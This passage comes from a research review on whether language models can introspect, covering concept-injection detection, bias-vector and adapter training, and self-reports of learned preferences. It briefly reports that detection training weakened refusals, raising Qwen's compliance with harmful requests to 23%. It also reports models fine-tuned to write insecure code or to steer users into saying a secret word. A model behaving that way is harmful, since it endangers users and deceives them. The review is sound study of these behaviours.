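Macar and colleagues got a larger improvement by training a single bias vector, a list of numbers added to the output of the MLP in layer 29. They used 8,000 trials, some with an injection and some without. The model had to respond either with "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word" followed by the concept, or with a plain denial. The original network's weights did not change.

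On 100 concepts not in the training trials, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with correct naming by 54.7. There were still no false positives. This training was imitation too, but the sentence the model had to imitate depended on whether the researchers had changed its activations. Other researchers have trained models for this task using larger changes to the weights.

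The bias vector is the same in every trial, so the information that a particular trial has an injection, or that the concept is bread, must come from the rest of the network. This is better evidence of unused capacity than the refusal experiment, where a lower threshold could explain the increase. Detection also improved when the injection came after the layer where the researchers added the bias vector, as expected if the vector strengthened later processing.

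The strongest gate was less active with the vector in place, and more of the influence on the answer came from the last few layers. The model may have been using another route that the gate normally overrides. Something similar may happen in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the signal of an injection drops just before the answer. In *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues do not determine whether the drop comes from learned denials, from ideas about AI in the pretraining text, or from late layers producing a cautious answer to an unfamiliar question.

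The bias vector did not improve Gemma's general self-knowledge. The table compares the model with and without the vector on two other tests.

| Test | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognised that someone else had written its previous reply | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Mentioned a hint that had changed its answer (general knowledge) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentioned a hint that had changed its answer (hard science) | 44.6% | 19.4% |

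The model's replies in these tests were also about half as long, and Macar and colleagues think the short, assertive sentences used in training caused much of the decline. That could explain the omitted hints, since a shorter explanation has less room for them. It is less clear that it explains why the model claimed to have written someone else's reply. The vector improved reports about injections but made another kind of report about the model's own processing less accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey considered the most mundane explanation for his results to be a set of separate circuits, each with a narrow use. The vector's side effects fit that explanation.

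### Monitor, default answer or alarm

The training experiments make it unlikely that DPO built a monitor from scratch. The training took only 5,000 preference pairs about ordinary tasks, and none of them rewarded the model for noticing a change in its activations. Many of the carriers seem to represent topics such as geology and astronomy, which a model would need to represent anyway to predict text.

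DPO must have done more than make "yes" less likely by the same amount in every trial. Gemma's base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection. If training had reduced both rates to 5%, the model would give fewer false alarms but still couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from those without. The finished model needs a "no" that an injection can weaken, which the gates provide. The evidence best fits a middle position, in which pretraining supplied features that respond to the injection and preference training linked them to a firm but reversible "no".

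That link might not be specific to introspection. If an injection just makes a model less sure of its answer, as Sridharan argued, it would make "yes" more common in a model that leans towards "no" and less common in one that leans towards "yes". This could explain why discrimination was negative after supervised fine-tuning and positive after DPO, if the earlier model leaned towards "yes". The gates are another reason to doubt that the link is specific to introspection, because they respond to emphatic negatives in ordinary text as well as to questions about injected thoughts.

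To test whether the gates are part of a general mechanism for saying "no", researchers could inject "bread" into the finished Gemma while asking it whether humans can breathe underwater. If the injection suppressed the same gates by the same amount, the gates would be part of such a mechanism. If the gates stayed active, the model would have to be treating the question about its own state differently. Comparing the raw scores for "yes" and "no" at each stage of OLMo's training would also help.

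Even a circuit that responds only during the detection question might just detect anomalies. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection unless the model also represented its own states. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

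Under the working definition used here, "I notice something unusual" can be introspective because the unusual state causes the report. "I notice a thought about bread" is a stronger claim, and it depends on the separate processes that name the concept. The gates respond to many different disturbances, which is one property Singh and colleagues look for in a genuine monitor. But a monitor should also inform other behaviour. The case that the circuit represents something about the model's own processing would be stronger if an injected concept made Gemma more cautious about an unrelated answer and resetting the gates removed that caution.

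## Does training on true reports about itself teach a model to introspect?

The preference pairs that made detection possible in OLMo were about ordinary tasks, and which of the two replies was better never depended on the model's activations. Developers can instead find out facts about a model and train it to report them.

A forum post that reads "I don't know who designed the Oslo opera house" is a report about its writer. Developers could instead ask a model the question many times and train it to give that same reply only if it never answers correctly, choosing a different reply if it knows the architects. Over thousands of such examples, an internal signal that it doesn't know the answer would help the model give the right reply, much as a parent's corrections help a child connect "it hurts" to their own pain.

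Other cues, such as the topic of the question, would also help. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it. Training on interventions reduced this reliance, as one would expect when the text doesn't reveal the answer. Training of this kind produced the bias vector that improved detection in Gemma.

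### Perez and Long's proposal

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a broader version of such training. They wanted evidence about whether AI systems have states such as pain or desire, which nobody can check from outside. They suggested training a model on many questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, in the hope that its accuracy would carry over to questions about those states.

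The questions with checkable answers include whether the model wrote a given passage, whether it would do better with space to work through a problem, which part of a prompt most influenced its answer, and whether it has a neuron for a particular feature. Perez and Long accept that a model could answer some of these without introspection, and may be unable to answer others by introspecting. They need only enough questions on which a model does better if it consults its own states.

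Researchers would leave whole categories of question out of the training. For example, they could train a model on questions about its uncertainty and performance, then ask it about its internal representations and what influenced its answers. If it also answered these accurately, it would have learned to apply new concepts to itself. Perez and Long think it might then apply "desire" correctly too.

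Researchers would also try to keep the model from finding the right answers in other ways, by removing text about it from its training data and limiting how much it can write before it replies. They would train a control model on similar questions that are not about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy?" They would then compare how often the two models claim to have desires. If the model trained on questions about itself says yes 30% of the time and the control 20%, the odds of a yes are about 1.7 times higher in the first model. Perez and Long would count that difference as the effect of introspection. But answering thousands of questions about itself might also make a model more willing to attribute things to itself in general, and comparing it with the control wouldn't separate that effect from introspection.

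Perez and Long say they are not confident the approach will work. Even a model that passed the test on unfamiliar categories might misreport its desires, because it could have learned to read some of its states and not others. A failure would be easier to interpret, since a model that can't generalize from some checkable questions to others gives little reason to trust its answers to uncheckable ones.

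### What transfer can show

High accuracy on the trained task is weak evidence of how the model achieves it. A model could detect injected concepts by learning to answer "yes" to any question whenever a vector is present. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman found signs of this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained the model using adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged. Even with very small adapters, the model detected injections well, but it also tended to wrongly answer "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection. This happened less with a larger adapter, which they used for their main experiments.

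Only the unrelated questions exposed the shortcut. More generally, researchers can look for a task where a general ability to monitor internal states would help but a shortcut for the trained task would not. They can start by testing new concepts, but the same shortcut may work for both "bread" and "butter". It probably wouldn't help the model explain how it reached an answer.

Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Someone who has learned to rate pain from one to ten may be no better at judging how sure they are of a date, though they introspect in both cases. Narrow training can also lead a model to use a broad ability on only one kind of question. But if a model succeeds only on the task it was trained on, a narrow skill explains that success at least as well as general introspection does.

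### Training models to notice injections

In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injected concepts. Half of the examples for this task had one of 500 concepts injected, which the model had to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The last quarter had either a random vector or no injection, and the correct reply was that there was nothing to detect. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

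After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections on 121 new concepts and named the concept in 71.2%. Before training, it detected 7.9%. Results varied widely between models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% after training. None of the seven models gave a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B did in 4% to 6% of trials when the researchers varied the position of the injection.

The detector was more selective than its accuracy suggests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors in ten ways and scaled them all to the same size. Gemma detected 89% of the kind used in training and about as many of the other kinds that pointed in similar directions, but only 1% to 9% of the kinds that pointed in quite different directions. It also dismissed 94% of random vectors, which its training treated as correct. But a random vector still changes the model's activations, so a model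 that monitored itself for tampering should have reported it.

The training also had drawbacks. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa applied the adapter to Gemma at less than full strength, they found the following trade-off.

| Strength of adapter | Detection | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
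| Full | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

The loss was largest for Gemma and smaller for the Qwen models. Training also weakened refusals. Without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect injections also resist their influence, by injecting vectors for wrong answers to factual questions. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent enough to give the wrong answer. Still, a genuine monitor should also affect other behaviour, and this detector apparently affected little besides the report.

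### Detecting, naming and using a concept

Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma in a way that ruled out several shortcuts. They added the vector only while the model processed the prompt, at the strength they had originally measured. They also varied the permitted replies. One prompt required the answer "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a general push towards "yes" would not have helped.

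On 50 new concepts, the trained model detected every injection without a false alarm. A version that also learned to name concepts was right 84.6% of the time, and some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". Without training, the model claimed an injection in 37.2% of trials with an injection and 75.4% of trials without one, even with an added instruction to reply concisely.

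Training the model only to detect concepts hardly helped it to name them, raising the share it named correctly from 0% to 2.6%. It seems to have learned to detect only that something was there, which is how Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the behaviour of untrained models.

Neither kind of training significantly changed how well the model could think about a word, or avoid thinking about it, while copying a sentence. This is weaker evidence against introspection, because controlling a state and noticing it are different abilities. For example, people who notice that they are thinking about an argument often can't stop.

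In another test, Thompson and colleagues asked questions about an injected concept that the model had to answer without naming it. When asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the untrained model output "living" for all six examples, including concrete and spears. The model trained to name concepts also output "living" for five, and for popes it output "Popes" instead of choosing either option. When asked for the opposite of champions, it output "champions". These answers suggest that training made the model better at producing the name associated with a vector without helping it reason about the concept. However, the researchers tried only about six concepts for each question, and the untrained model also did badly, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

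More encouragingly, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) trained small models to identify which of several sentences contained an injection, and the models also got better at an untrained task, judging which of two injections was stronger. Varying the layer of the injection helped, but training with random noise instead of meaningful concepts did not produce a skill that generalised. The paper suggests that the models learned a general way to read disturbances in their own activations.

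The two tasks may be too similar to support that conclusion. If a model learns to score how disturbed each sentence is and pick the one with the highest score, it could use the same scores to identify the stronger of two injections without further learning. That would be real transfer, but it would show only that the model can measure one kind of disturbance in two settings.

### Reporting learned preferences

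Injected concepts are artificial, and it would be more useful if models could report what guides their decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and asked the models to describe them. The preferences belonged to 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight ω between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total:

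score(option) = Σᵢ ωᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of attribute i on a common scale. Suppose, leaving the other attributes aside, that Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 100 for natural light. A condo that scores 0.8 for height and 0.3 for light gets −18, and one that scores 0.2 for both gets 8. Macbeth chooses the second condo, even though it is darker, because he dislikes high ceilings so much.

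The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues had the models choose between new pairs of options and estimated the learned weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they then showed the models more pairs and asked how heavily the models were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about characters like Macbeth can't explain the result.

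Next, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In people, the highest correlation anyone has found between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had not been taught. The models made decisions for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean, using their existing assumptions about each one, and then reported the weights behind those decisions. After the report training, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

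This is the most impressive transfer in these studies, but it may not require access to the decision process. A model's idea of Jean Valjean could guide both its choices and its reports, and training may have taught it to express that idea better on a scale from −100 to 100. An outside model with the same training and the same idea of the character might have predicted GPT-4o's weights just as well, but none of the three experiments made that comparison. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. They suggest that learning a preference might also create a disposition to describe it correctly, without any introspection.

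### Tendencies nobody described to the model

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) had already found that models can describe broader tendencies they have learned from examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated three of its experiments. One model learned to prefer risky gambles, another learned to write insecure code, and a third learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The training examples showed the behaviour but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models often described their behaviour correctly, with answers such as "The code I write is insecure".

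Bozoukov and colleagues found that a model with only the simplest possible kind of adapter, in a single layer, described itself correctly in every reply about risk, 85% of replies about code, and 56% to 66% of replies about the game. They got similar results when they replaced the adapter with one vector, added to the activations whatever the prompt.

A constant vector can't carry information about what the model is doing at a given moment. It might represent something like "risk", which would make the model more likely both to gamble and to answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. This would be causal bypassing, since the report wouldn't depend on the tendency to gamble. The secret-word game is particularly open to this objection, since a "ring" vector could supply the answer directly.

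The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and neither did much to produce the description associated with the other. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models have separate representations for each domain rather than a unified self-awareness. But we would expect separate directions even if a single mechanism read both, because risk and insecure code are different things to report. In people, a single ability to report colours would still depend on different signals for red and green.

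A better test would use cases where the model departs from its usual behaviour. Researchers could find gambles on which the risk-seeking model still chooses the safe option, and ask which option it is inclined to choose. An answer of "take the risk" would come from a stored description of itself. If it correctly picked the safe option, it would be using something about the decision at hand, although it might be silently making the choice first and then reporting it.

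### Stored facts or current monitoring

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of such reports inside open models. They trained Qwen3 models on choices for 100 characters, but not on reports. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the choices long before it could describe them. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

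Learning to act on a preference doesn't automatically teach a model to describe it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also made good choices, but their reports ended up somewhat opposed to those choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

The difference between the two stages of the larger model seems to depend on where it stored the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer and found that the preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the version that reported them well. They suspect that the model already had a mechanism for putting such information into words, but that this mechanism could use only information from earlier layers. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate, although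 its training still included no examples of correct reports.

The researchers also compared which adapter weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one on each stage of the larger model, so that each pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data. The weights that mattered for the two tasks were more similar in the accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). When the researchers switched on only the weights most important for one task, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same performance on the other task.

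The results varied considerably within each group, so the measure can't establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. All the models that reported accurately were also built on the later stage, so some other effect of longer training might have contributed. Even so, the results are good evidence that the reports and the choices had a common source, not only that they agree.

The model's choices and reports probably both drew on stored knowledge. Someone who always buys the cheapest ticket can use the same remembered rule to choose a ticket and to explain the choice, without observing the choice as it happens. Similarly, Qwen could use one stored preference to pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa and to say how much Samsa cares about noise. The report would depend on what guides the choice, as a grounded report should, but not on any monitoring of the choice as it was made.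 Researchers could test whether a model monitors the decision itself by temporarily changing how much the machine's noise influences one choice, leaving the stored preference alone, and checking whether the report changes too.

### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about their internal workings that other methods had established. The model being explained stayed fixed, and a fine-tuned copy of it gave the explanations. The researchers also trained different models to explain the same target, which provides the outside comparison missing from the work on preferences.

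Two of the tasks concerned Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations, for instance by swapping in activations from a sentence about Rome while it completed one about Paris. In the other, it had to predict how removing a hint would change its answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was entirely correct.

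| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama did. The hint result is relevant to the reasoning models that failed to mention hints, because it shows that a model can learn to predict a hint's effect. But Qwen might do this by silently answering the question with and without the hint. Models probably use the same kind of self-simulation to predict single letters of their answers.

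The third task was to describe what a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B responds to, such as city names. The researchers inserted the feature's vector into the explainer, the model writing the description, as though the vector were a word. After training on its own features, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing new ones, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two Llama models' activations. Llama 8B did better on its own features and Qwen did better on its own answers, so the results aren't simply due to one model being more capable.

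Close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B did just as well as the model itself. The previous version, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and the assistant version of the same model scored 77.1. On a harder test, describing complete activations instead of single features, Llama 3 8B again nearly matched Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen scored less than half as much. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the models' activations. So any model that represents things in nearly the same way seems to have the advantage, as in the grammar experiments. The two tasks on Qwen compared it with a model from another family, so similarity could explain some or all of the advantage there too.

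The explanations generalised to new features and to kinds of activation absent from the training. Li and colleagues also say that privileged access extends across tasks, meaning that the model had an advantage in each of three tasks after separate training on each. They did not test whether a model trained to describe features could predict the effect of a hint.

### Access or words

A model's activations contain much of the information needed to report an injected concept before the model has had any training in how to report it. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find which of nine sentences contained an injection, using the activations of OLMo 3 32B at the point where the model was about to answer. When the model still had random weights, before any pretraining, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time,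 while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. By the end, the model reached 89.6%.

Even in a random network, a disturbance leaves traces in later activations that a classifier can learn to read, but nobody would say that such a network introspects. Finding this kind of information in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model already had access to it in any interesting sense and lacked only the words to report it. The model also needs some way to use the information in its answer.

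Training on injections seems mainly to supply that link. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that, in the trained Gemma, the effects of different concepts gradually turned towards a shared direction that led the model to report an injection. The untrained model transformed the same vectors just as predictably, but towards a direction that did not produce a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation instead of building a new one. The training taught more than vocabulary, since the model could already say "yes" and "bread", but it may have fallen far short of teaching the model to monitor itself.

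Li and colleagues' results fit a similar account. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing its own features, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Llama already used these features in its own computation, so it mostly had to learn how to describe them. In the preference experiments, by contrast, Atkinson and colleagues made reports more accurate without teaching the model anything about reporting. They changed where the model stored a preference, so that it could use its existing ability to describe preferences.

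None of these studies included the test that Perez and Long proposed, in which a model learns to answer several kinds of question about itself and is then tested on a very different kind. At most, accuracy carried over from preferences the researchers had taught the model to preferences it already had, and the form of the question stayed the same. Gemma's bias vector made some other self-reports worse. A stronger test would train a model to report injections, preferences and the effects of hints, then ask it which of its answers were guesses. A closely related model would get the same training and try to identify those guesses from the text alone. If the first model did better, particularly on questions the two would answer differently, similarity between the models or a trick learned for one task could not easily explain its success.
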